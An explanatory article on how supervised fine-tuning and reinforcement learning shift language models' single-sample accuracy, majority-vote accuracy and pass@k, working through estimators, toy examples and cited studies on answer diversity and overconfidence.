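# How supervised fine-tuning can trade pass@k for accuracy, and whether reinforcement learning improves both

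## Single-sample accuracy, majority voting and pass@k

A language model that attempts the same mathematics problem many times will usually give several different answers, so researchers can measure how often a single attempt is right, or how many problems the model solves at least once in, say, 100 attempts. Further training often moves these two scores in different directions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on worked solutions to grade-school problems. With repeated passes over the same solutions, single-attempt accuracy kept rising, but the share of problems solved within 100 attempts peaked after the first few passes and then fell. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) discussed the same trade-off and reported that training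 with reinforcement learning instead raised both scores. Later studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning generally improves both.

### Training, sampling and temperature

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of general text. The resulting network, before fine-tuning, is called the base model. It continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which completed a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name and then continued with fragments about Florida, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

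Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on a much smaller set of examples, here problems paired with worked solutions. At each position in a solution, training raises the probability of the example's token. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over the tokens. It does not depend on whether the model's own final answers are right, and producing a correct solution by another route does not reduce it. An epoch is one full pass through the examples, and a checkpoint is a saved state of the model during training. Most of the comparisons that matter here are between two checkpoints.

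Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own output. The model samples answers to a problem, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Many papers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes it, a fixed rule compares the output with a reference answer, without human judgement. Lambert contrasts SFT, which adjusts the model token by token towards a specific text, with RL from human feedback, which scores the whole response and shows the model which responses to avoid. The same contrast applies when the reward is for correctness.

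To write an answer, the model draws one token at a time from its predicted probabilities. The software divides the network's raw scores by a setting called temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature above 1 spreads probability more evenly across tokens. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable next token. This is called greedy decoding, and it gives one fixed answer per problem.

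The best sampling temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a family of OpenAI models for writing programs. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with 100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when there are many of them and only one has to succeed. The scores below therefore depend on the sampling settings as well as the model.

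### The four scores

Greedy accuracy is the share of problems that the model solves under greedy decoding. Pass@1 is the average probability that one sampled answer is correct, which *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes as the average success rate at a given temperature. The two tend to move together, but on a single problem greedy accuracy is either 0 or 1, while pass@1 can be 0.4. Greedy decoding also doesn't always produce the model's most common answer. The probability of a final answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that end in it, and greedy decoding follows only one line by taking the most likely token at each step.

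Havrilla and colleagues use "maj@1" to mean greedy accuracy, which is measured on one greedy answer per question, with no majority vote despite the name. Cobbe and colleagues' "test@1" is also greedy accuracy, while their "test@100" uses samples at temperature 0.7. Both papers therefore compare a greedy score with a sampled one, so the scores differ in temperature as well as in the number of attempts.

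Majority-vote accuracy, or maj@k, is the share of problems for which the most common final answer among k samples is correct. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 solutions per problem and kept the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistaken ones reach many different answers.

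In majority voting, the largest group of matching answers wins, even if it holds less than half of the samples, as *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) states explicitly. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) handles ties by giving a problem half credit if the right answer ties with one other for first place, a third if it ties with two, and so on. This equals the average accuracy of choosing among the tied answers at random.

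Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Some papers call it coverage. Suppose that a single sample solves a given problem with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average of this over its problems. Chen and colleagues show three programming tasks on which their largest Codex model had p of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten samples almost always solve the first and solve the second about 84% of the time. The third is nearly hopeless at ten samples (5%) but comes to 39% with 100.

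In practice nobody knows p. The obvious move is to draw n samples, count the c correct ones and put c/n into the formula in place of p, but the result is too low on average. Take a problem with p = 0.01 and let n and k both be 100. True pass@100 is 0.63, while the plug-in estimate averages 0.47. The trouble is that the formula bends: a run of luck that doubles the number of correct samples adds less to the estimate than a run of bad luck takes away. Chen and colleagues therefore use

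pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. If one sample in 200 is correct, half of all possible choices of 100 leave it out, and the estimate is 0.5. When there are fewer than k wrong samples, every choice contains a correct one and the estimate is 1. Each choice of k samples is a fair draw of k independent attempts, so the average over all of them is right in expectation, and a short calculation with the binomial distribution gives back exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. The estimator needs n to be at least k. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per task to report values of k up to 100.

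### What each score depends on

Pass@1 is the average of p over the problems, so raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 on one problem increases it as much as raising p from 0 to 0.1 on another.

Majority voting depends less on the size of p than on its rank, because the most probable answer wins given enough samples. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) sets this out for multiple-choice questions: maj@k on a problem tends to 1 if the correct answer is the most probable, and to 0 if any single wrong answer is more probable. For example, if a model picks the right option out of three 40% of the time, a large vote is almost always right when the remaining 60% splits evenly between the two wrong options, but almost always wrong when it all goes to one of them. Pass@1 and pass@k are the same in both cases.

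The number of samples a majority vote needs depends on the gap in probability between the two leading answers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimates that when the probabilities differ by d, it takes up to about 4/d² samples to tell with 95% confidence which answer leads. A gap of 0.1 needs as many as 400 samples, and a gap of 0.3 needs fewer than 50. Once the leader is clear, more samples don't change the result, so majority-voting accuracy levels off while pass@k keeps rising.

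*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) points out that pass@k depends only on p, so it doesn't measure how varied the correct solutions are. Since (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk) when p is small, a problem with p well above 1/k is almost certain to be solved within k attempts, and one with p well below 1/k is almost certain not to be. At large k, the score is therefore roughly a count of the problems whose p is above 1/k, and whether a problem has p of 0.3 or 0.9 makes almost no difference.

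*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the importance of low values of p by testing Pythia, a family of open models, on 128 problems from MATH, a harder benchmark of competition-style questions. On each problem, the gap between pass@k and 100% shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over problems improved much more slowly, following a power law. The paper proves that this happens exactly when the values of p are concentrated near zero in a particular way, so that a small group of very hard problems determines how fast the average improves.

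### Two checkpoints on ten problems

Suppose a model's trainers test an early and a late checkpoint from SFT on the same ten problems.

| Problems | p, early checkpoint | p, late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Four easy ones | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Two middling ones | 0.35 (one wrong answer has 0.45) | 0.7 |
| Four hard ones | 0.05 (a wrong answer dominates) | 0.001 (a wrong answer dominates) |

The scores follow by arithmetic.

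| Score | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Majority vote, many samples | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Pass@4 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Pass@16 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Pass@96 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Pass@1 improves because the easy and middling problems gain a lot. The hard ones lose almost everything they had, but they had so little that it hardly shows: four problems at 0.05 contribute 0.02 to the early checkpoint's pass@1 of 0.33. The vote improves because the correct answer overtakes its rival on the two middling problems. On the hard problems the vote was already losing and had nothing to give up. (With 96 samples in place of "many", the early checkpoint would still win the vote on a middling problem about one time in seven, since 0.35 and 0.45 are not far apart.)

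Pass@96 falls for the same reason that the other two scores barely change. At 96 attempts, the dividing line, 1/k, is about 0.01. The per-sample success rates on the hard problems start above this line, giving each problem a 99% chance of at least one correct sample, and end below it, giving each a 9% chance. The improvements on the other six problems don't raise pass@96, because the early checkpoint already solved all of them. The late checkpoint has the higher pass@k for up to three attempts and the lower from four onwards. The point where they switch is the crossover, the number of samples beyond which a trained model's pass@k falls below that of the model it started from.

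A gain in pass@1 does not have to come with a large loss in pass@k. If the hard problems had fallen from 0.05 to 0.03, with the other changes as before, pass@1 would have risen to 0.51 and pass@96 would have dropped only to 0.98. The large loss comes from pushing p below 1/k, and whether SFT does that has to be measured in each case.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found a pattern of this kind in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on GSM8K. With longer SFT the average p went up, but the values drifted apart, towards 0 on some problems and towards 1 on others. They express the effect as an inequality. For k of 2 or more, average pass@k is at most

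1 − (m² + v)^(k/2)

where m is the average failure rate of a single attempt and v is the variance of p across problems. Lower m raises this ceiling and higher v lowers it. In the ten-problem example m falls from 0.67 to 0.50 while v rises from 0.06 to 0.17.

The inequality is exact at k = 2 and a good description at other small k, but it explains less at large k. For 96 attempts, the ceiling is practically 1 for both checkpoints in the example, though one of them scores 0.64. A large-k score depends on how many values of p have fallen close to zero, which can't be determined from the variance because it measures only how much the values have spread out.

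### When each score matters in use

Pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise the correct sample. Chen and colleagues describe it as the best of k attempts, as picked by an oracle that knows the tests. In some fields a program can do the picking. Unit tests run code on known cases, and proof assistants such as Lean check formal proofs step by step. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open coding model 250 attempts at each of a set of real software bugs and checked the fixes with the projects' own tests. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. For a user who can check many samples this way, the late checkpoint in the ten-problem example would be worse than the earlier one.

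Proof checkers are more trustworthy than unit tests. A proof that passes the checker is correct, but wrong code can pass a set of unit tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) notes that drawing more samples does not separate these false positives from real solutions. Part of a high pass@k measured with unit tests may therefore come from incorrect code.

Ordinary mathematics questions come with no checker when a model is used, so majority voting is one of the few ways to turn many samples into one answer. It needs only final answers that a program can compare. Brown and colleagues found that pass@k for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, rose on MATH problems from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, they tried majority voting and learned scoring models to choose an answer without knowing the solution, and accuracy improved at best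 from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra samples contained new correct answers, but the selection methods mostly failed to select them.

The gap between majority-vote accuracy and pass@k is narrower in current reasoning models at modest sample counts, but it remains. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open models on 150 recent competition questions. A majority vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was correct 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the responses only 43% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among them would have fixed fewer than half of the errors.

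Pass@k results at very large k deserve some suspicion in any setting. Brown and colleagues observe that a model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability will solve every problem given enough samples. Pass@k is therefore meaningful only when k is a number of samples that someone might actually draw.

Pass@k also indicates whether RL will have correct answers to reinforce, since it can only reinforce those the model happens to sample. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, draws a group of answers to one problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. For this reason, Rath and colleagues dropped such problems before training, along with those the model always got right.

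*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes using pass@k at large k to choose the SFT checkpoint that will have the best pass@1 after RL. The ten-problem example shows why that might work. With groups of eight, the early checkpoint produces at least one correct answer to a hard problem in about a third of its groups. The late checkpoint, which scores higher on pass@1 and majority vote, does so in fewer than 1% of its groups.

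## When supervised fine-tuning lowers pass@k and when it raises it

The numbers in the ten-problem example were invented, but Cobbe and colleagues measured the trade-off in 2021 while building verifiers. A verifier is a second model that reads a finished solution and estimates the probability that it is correct. In their system, a fine-tuned model called the generator wrote 100 solutions to a problem, and the verifier picked one. The system could solve a problem only if at least one of the 100 solutions was correct, so the generator's pass@100 mattered more than the accuracy of its first answer.

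Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned their generator, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, for up to 100 epochs on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, with solutions written by humans. Greedy accuracy kept rising even though the model soon began to overfit and its loss on unseen solutions got worse. Pass@100, however, fell after the first few epochs. They attributed this to overconfidence, in which a model that repeatedly sees the same solutions becomes too sure of its predictions and its samples cover fewer possible solutions. They stopped training the generator after 2 epochs, but trained for 20 when fine-tuning without a verifier, which they judged by greedy accuracy.

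Part of the fall in pass@k could come from the fixed sampling temperature, since an overconfident model may need a higher temperature than it did earlier in training.

### Measured curves in newer models

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for 10 epochs on 30,000 rephrased training problems from GSM8K and MATH. Each dataset has about 7,500 training problems, so each epoch covered the average original problem at least twice. At each checkpoint, the researchers drew 100 samples per test problem. Pass@1 kept improving with longer training, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier.

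The paper also compares the best checkpoint with the last one after searching for the best temperature between 0.8 and 1.8. It labels the results Gemma in one place and Qwen in another, so it is unclear which model they describe.

| Score | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@2 | 56.5% | 54.7% |
| Pass@4 | 66.6% | 64.8% |
| Pass@8 | 76.0% | 73.7% |

A better temperature did not remove the loss, but the loss was only about two points at these values of k, which is less than descriptions of "collapse" might suggest. Even pass@2 had fallen from its peak by the end of training, which is surprising for such a small k.

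The estimator doesn't explain the result either. Dang and colleagues used the plug-in estimate, which is too low on average. With 100 samples and k = 4, however, this bias is at most about 0.6 percentage points, and it affects both checkpoints.

As training went on, Gemma-2-2B's samples on GSM8K became more alike. Among 100 samples, Dang and colleagues found fewer distinct final answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic operations. The texts also varied less in meaning, which they measured using a separate language model. The model had come to favour one line of reasoning per problem, as well as one answer.

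In a second experiment by the same group, fine-tuning did not lower pass@k. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it for 5 epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of 114,000 mathematics, science and programming questions with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They tested it on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Pass@1 grew steadily throughout. Pass@16 and pass@32 also grew, though more slowly after the early epochs, despite a fall in the number of distinct answers per problem.

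So a model's answers can become less varied while its pass@k goes up. This makes sense if the answers that disappear are mostly wrong. The evidence is limited, with only 40 samples on each of 30 problems, and 40 samples will often include no correct answer to a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts.

### A test outside mathematics

It is hard to tell how much variety a good model should have in mathematics. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, avoided this problem by using tic-tac-toe and three larger variants. Many positions in these games have several optimal moves, and a search program can find all of them, or a close approximation in the largest game.

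They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, another Alibaba model, for 18 epochs on three of the games and 12 on the fourth. They then sampled eight moves in each of 200 positions per game, half from the training data and half new. They measured variety by entropy, which is zero when the model always makes the same move and grows as its choices spread more evenly.

Better play leaves less room for variety, so they worked out how much entropy a player of given accuracy could have at most. For a position with n legal moves, of which m are optimal, a player who makes an optimal move with probability p has an entropy of no more than

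h(p) + p log₂ m + (1 − p) log₂(n − m)

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The player reaches this limit by choosing evenly among the optimal moves and evenly among the rest. With six legal moves, two of them optimal, a player who is right 90% of the time can have up to 1.57 bits. A perfect player can still have 1 bit, by alternating at random between the two good moves.

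The fine-tuned models mostly ended up well below this limit, though the true gap is somewhat smaller than measured because eight samples give a slightly low estimate of entropy. Entropy dropped within the first few epochs, faster than accuracy rose, and models trained on a single move per position often became nearly deterministic long before they played well. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 barely helped, increasing the entropy of whole games by 0.09 for the fine-tuned model, compared with 0.73 for the original.

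The most useful comparison is between two versions of the training data that differed only in the variety of target moves. In both, a position with three optimal moves appeared three times, but one version showed the same move each time and the other showed all three. Models trained on all the optimal moves kept considerably more entropy at similar accuracy, at least when the examples also included written reasoning. Without the reasoning, they were often less accurate than models trained on a single move.

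Sha and colleagues did not measure pass@k. Low entropy doesn't always reduce it, because a model may always make the same good move. But a nearly deterministic model that is often wrong will repeat its mistakes, so extra samples will rarely help.

### Training on a stronger model's solutions

The studies that found gains in pass@k looked at distillation, which is SFT on solutions from a stronger model, called the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics, with a public model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning it on 800,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1. On the 2025 AIME, the distilled model had the higher pass@k at every k. Its pass@256 was 70.0%, against 56.7% for the base model. Doubling the base model's attempts to 512 did not improve its score.

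With 30 problems, those percentages mean 21 solved against 17. The two models also ran with different settings. The distilled model used the prompt and the temperature of 0.6 that its user guide recommends, while the base model was given only the question and sampled at 0.9, which Kim and colleagues chose to keep answers varied. The size of the gain is uncertain, but the gain is probably real, since the two models ranked in the same order on the hardest questions of MATH500, a standard set of 500 test problems from MATH.

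Kim and colleagues then asked whether the student had learned a better way of reasoning from its teacher or mathematics that it did not know before. To find out, they trained their own distilled model from the same base. They sampled 256 answers from the base model to each of the 7,500 MATH training questions and dropped every question it never got right. For each remaining question, they collected up to four correct solutions from QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, and fine-tuned on those. They called the result the reasoning-only model because they reasoned that it could learn the teacher's style but no new knowledge.

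The distilled model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%. As k grew, the base model's pass@k caught up with the distilled model's and overtook it on both benchmarks. In a repeat with Qwen2.5-3B, the two pass@k curves also converged. Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation raises pass@k only when it brings new knowledge.

I would not lean on this conclusion too heavily, to borrow a phrase that reviewers like; the experiment cannot carry it.

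The base model had solved 97.2% of the training questions at least once, so the filter removed only about 210 of the 7,500. The two distilled models differ mainly in the amount of data (fewer than 30,000 solutions against 800,000), the teacher, and the range of subjects. In the later NeurIPS version, *RLVR vs. Distillation*, Kim and colleagues call the role of new knowledge a conjecture.

In their question-by-question results, the base model solved 18 of the MATH500 problems only one to four times each in 256 attempts. The reasoning-only model failed all 256 attempts on seven of these, while DeepSeek's distilled model did so on two. Some of these failures are due to chance, since a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 yields no correct answer in 256 new samples about 37% of the time. If the 18 problems were spread evenly between one and four correct samples, chance alone would leave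 two or three of them unsolved, which is about as many as the distilled model failed but fewer than the reasoning-only model did.

Kim and colleagues also tested a version of the same base model that another group had trained with RL. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, and its majority-vote accuracy over 256 samples rose from 72.0% to 80.8%. Pass@256 fell from 97.2% to 97.0%, a difference of one problem. Of the 18 hard problems, three dropped to zero correct samples, about as many as would be expected by chance. These results suggest that RL barely changed which problems the model could solve, and that the small distillation run reduced performance on the hardest problems more than RL did.

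### Counting distinct correct solutions

Pass@k does not show whether a model has found new ways to solve a problem. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) counted distinct solutions. They drew 256 samples per problem, separated the correct from the incorrect, grouped solutions that shared enough short sequences of characters, and counted each group as one distinct solution. Their SFT models were again DeepSeek's public models distilled from R1.

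| Starting model and test | Distinct correct solutions, before and after SFT | Distinct incorrect solutions, before and after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 4.4 → 22.2 | 88.2 → 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 7.3 → 39.1 | 82.5 → 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2024 | 7.5 → 38.5 | 157.5 → 26.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 0.6 → 34.4 | 237.6 → 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AMC 2023 | 32.8 → 24.1 | 98.2 → 7.7 |

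The number of correct solutions multiplied on AIME and doubled on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, from 23.6 to 48.9 for the 7B model. The exception is the 14B model on AMC, an easier competition than AIME, where the starting model already had many correct solutions.

Matsutani and colleagues describe SFT as preserving incorrect solutions, which fits the 1.5B model but hardly fits the larger ones. For the 14B model on AIME, the number of distinct solutions fell from 165 to 65, while the number of correct ones increased fivefold. The OpenThoughts run showed the same pattern, with less variety overall but more among the correct answers.

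The number of distinct correct solutions tends to rise with accuracy even if the model has learned no new method, because a model with five correct samples can't have more than five distinct correct solutions. The increase also depends on how similar solutions are grouped. With a looser similarity threshold, the 7B model's count on AIME 2024 rose only from 3.3 to 5.6. The two Qwen2.5-Math base models were also limited to 4,096 tokens per answer, against 16,000 for the distilled models, so equal numbers of samples did not mean equal computation.

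Matsutani and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 5 epochs on s1K-1.1, which has 1,000 problems with one solution each. The fine-tuned model produced more distinct correct solutions than the base model. Fine-tuning for several passes over a small dataset can therefore still increase this number, at least when the training solutions are long reasoning traces from a strong teacher.

### Which conditions go with a fall

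Some of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from their different baselines. Cobbe et al., Dang et al. and Havrilla et al. compared later SFT checkpoints with earlier ones, in Havrilla et al.'s case Llama-2 models after two and four epochs. Kim et al. and Matsutani et al. compared a finished SFT model with the base model. Suppose that a base model solves 50% of problems within 100 attempts, 70% after two epochs of SFT and 60% after ten. Comparing the two checkpoints shows a loss of ten points, even though the final model is still ten points above the base model.

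| Run | Training solutions | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, GPT-3 6B | 7,500, up to 100 epochs | Earlier checkpoints | Pass@100 falls after the first few epochs |
| Dang and colleagues, two small models | 30,000, 10 epochs | Earlier checkpoints | Pass@4 and pass@32 peak early |
| Dang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 114,000, 5 epochs | Earlier checkpoints | Pass@16 and pass@32 rise more slowly, no fall |
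| Kim and colleagues, reasoning-only model | Under 30,000 | Base model | Higher at small k, curves meet and cross |
| Kim and colleagues, DeepSeek's 1.5B model | 800,000 | Base model | Higher at every k tested |
| Matsutani and colleagues, 1.5B model on s1K-1.1 | 1,000, 5 epochs | Base model | More distinct correct solutions |

A fall in pass@k is best linked to repeated passes over a fixed set of solutions, because within a single run the model, data and test stay the same and only the training time changes. The total amount of training doesn't explain the difference between runs. Counting repeats, the OpenThoughts model trained on about 570,000 solutions without a fall in pass@k, while Cobbe and colleagues' generator was already close to its peak after two epochs, or 15,000 solutions. But the two runs also differ in model, solution length and test, so this comparison is only suggestive.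 The s1K-1.1 result is compatible with the link, because a model's pass@k can be higher than its base model's but lower than it was earlier in training.

The effect of narrow targets, where the training data shows one solution though several would work, has the cleanest experimental support because Sha and colleagues changed almost nothing else. But their experiments measured the variety of moves in small board games, so they don't show whether training on several solutions per problem would protect pass@k in mathematics. The reasoning-only model lost its advantage at large k even though it had up to four solutions per problem.

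A student model can lose pass@k even when its teacher is strong. QwQ-32B solved 76.7% of the 2025 AIME problems within 64 attempts, far more than its student could in 256, yet the student's pass@k did not improve at large k. The source of the solutions does affect accuracy. Test accuracy rose by 0.8 points when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B base model on its own correct answers, and by 11.6 points when they used correct answers from the RL-trained version. They did not report pass@k for these two runs.

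The starting model matters partly because it limits how much further training can gain or lose. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B already solved 486 of the 500 MATH500 problems within 256 attempts, so further training could add at most 14 and could lose many more. Llama-3.1-8B had almost no correct solutions on AIME and could hardly get worse. This explanation is consistent with the 14B model's loss of correct solutions on AMC, but it doesn't explain why the reasoning-only model also failed to gain on AIME, where the base model left 13 problems unsolved.

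Dang and colleagues found that pass@k fell relative to an earlier SFT checkpoint at k as low as 2. Compared with the base model, however, the reasoning-only model scored higher at small k, and its advantage disappeared only as k grew, so a test with only a few samples would have shown an improvement.

The studies that found gains are not fully independent, because Kim and colleagues and Matsutani and colleagues both relied on DeepSeek's distilled models, including the same 1.5B one. Matsutani and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not control for differences in training data. The distilled models were all trained with a large dataset, a strong teacher, broad subject matter and long reasoning traces. To separate these factors, researchers would need to fine-tune copies of one base model on 30,000 and on 800,000 solutions from the same teacher, measuring pass@k before training and after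 every epoch.

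## Why repeated training on fixed solutions narrows a model's answers

Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall in pass@100 to overconfidence. The SFT loss formula shows how repeated training on the same solutions could cause this overconfidence.

### What the loss rewards

Researchers call this loss cross-entropy. For M training problems x, each with one written solution y, it is

L = −(1/M) Σ log p(y | x)

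where p(y | x) is the probability that the model writes exactly that solution, i.e. the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training lowers the loss by changing the raw scores behind those probabilities. At each position, a step of gradient descent raises the score of the reference token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's current probability. It lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability.

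Suppose a solution can open in three ways. The reference solution's first token has probability 0.5, a token that opens another valid solution has 0.3, and a token that leads to a mistake has 0.2. One step of size 1 on the scores changes these to 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. The other valid solution loses more than the mistake does, simply because it was more probable. (A real network can't move each score separately, since the same parameters produce all of them, but the pressure has the same direction.)

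If 70% of people would open a solution one way and 30% another, then over an endless supply of fresh problems, cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model assigns those openings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A fixed training set pairs each problem with one solution and repeats that pair every epoch. A large network can recognise the individual problem, so it can keep lowering the loss by moving the probability of that one solution towards 1, even though the openings still split 70/30 across the training set as a whole.

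Unseen problems resemble the training problems, so the model also assigns high probability to a single answer on them. But it hasn't trained on reference solutions to those problems, so that answer may be wrong.

### How accuracy rises while the test loss worsens

Suppose a model is tested on ten unseen problems that ask only for an answer. Early in training, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on six of them and 0.3 on the other four, where a wrong answer is more probable. Later, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on seven problems and 0.01 on three.

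| Score | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Pass@1 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.79 | 1.42 |
| Pass@16 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

When a problem's success probability drops from 0.3 to 0.01, its pass@1 falls by only 0.29, but its loss rises from 1.2 to 4.6. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so three such problems outweigh the improvement on the other seven. The same three problems also lower pass@16.

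A rising test loss is therefore a reason to check pass@k, but pass@k may not have fallen. When the training data contains worked solutions, the loss measures the probability of one particular text, and it can rise because the model now assigns more probability to a different correct solution.

### Confidence and the number of attempts

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) measured how much this training can narrow a model's answers. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems and tested it on 500 others. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

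| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

A larger model did not avoid the problem. With Llama-3-70B, pass@256 fell from 68.8% to 44.2% over the same four epochs.

These losses are much bigger than the two points Dang and colleagues found, but part of the drop probably came from the model guessing a narrower range of answers. The clearest case is AIME 2024, where pass@4k for the 8B model fell from 80.5% to 35.8%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking them at random would solve about 98% of the problems within 4,000 attempts, more than the model did at any epoch. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers too, so some of the early pass@4k on MATH may also have come from guessing.

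On the training set, cross-entropy, pass@1 and pass@k for every k have the same optimum, a probability of 1 for the right answer to every problem. Maximising pass@1 conflicts with maximising pass@k only on unseen problems, where the model can't be right every time and has to divide its probability among candidate answers. Chen, Raventós and colleagues are therefore a little loose in describing cross-entropy as misaligned with pass@N (their name for pass@k) on the grounds that minimising it amounts to maximising pass@1 on the training set.

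A model with higher pass@1 can have lower pass@k, as an example with two problems shows. One model is certain of its answers and gets one right and one wrong, so it scores 50% however many attempts it makes. Another model gives the right answer to each problem with probability 0.1. Its pass@1 is 10%, but with seven or more attempts per problem it solves more than half of them on average.

The best level of confidence can be calculated. Suppose that a model's preferred answer is right on 80% of problems and its second choice on the remaining 20%, and that the model cannot tell these problems apart. If it gives the preferred answer probability q and the second choice 1 − q, the chance that N attempts all fail is

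0.8(1 − q)^N + 0.2q^N

For N above 1, the chance that all N attempts fail is smallest when (1 − q)/q = (0.2/0.8)^(1/(N−1)). The best q is 1 with one attempt, 0.8 with two and 0.59 with five, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows. With five attempts, a model with the best q solves 97.6% of problems, while a model with q = 0.99 solves 81%.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues prove a general version. Let a be the share of problems on which the model's top answer is right, and suppose that its top k answers include the right one on at least 1 − ε of the problems. Then the best probability for the top answer is at most

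1 − (k − 1) / [(k − 1)^(N/(N−1)) · (a/(1 − a − ε))^(1/(N−1)) + 1]

which falls towards 1/k as N grows. They also prove a lower bound, by which confidence has to be high when N is small. Both results treat the model as equally confident on every problem. A model that knew which of its answers were reliable could be certain of those and spread its guesses on the rest.

The fine-tuned Llama model instead assigned higher probability to its greedy answers with every epoch, and by the end only a small portion of its high-confidence answers were correct.

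Training on easy problems can lower pass@k even before the model has seen any problem twice. At two points in the first epoch, the researchers calculated how a training step on new problems of each difficulty level would affect pass@256 on the test set. After 11% of the epoch, a step on problems of any level would have raised it. After 86%, a step on the easiest problems would have lowered it, and a step on the next easiest would no longer have raised it. The model is already confident on easy problems, so further training on them mostly makes it more confident. Repeated epochs would have a similar effect on every problem the model has already fitted.

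### A loss that limits confidence

The remedy that Chen, Raventós and colleagues propose is to train on pass@N directly. Their loss for one example, which they call direct coverage optimization (DCO), is

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

where p is the probability of the reference answer. Its gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

F = N(1 − p)^(N−1) p / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

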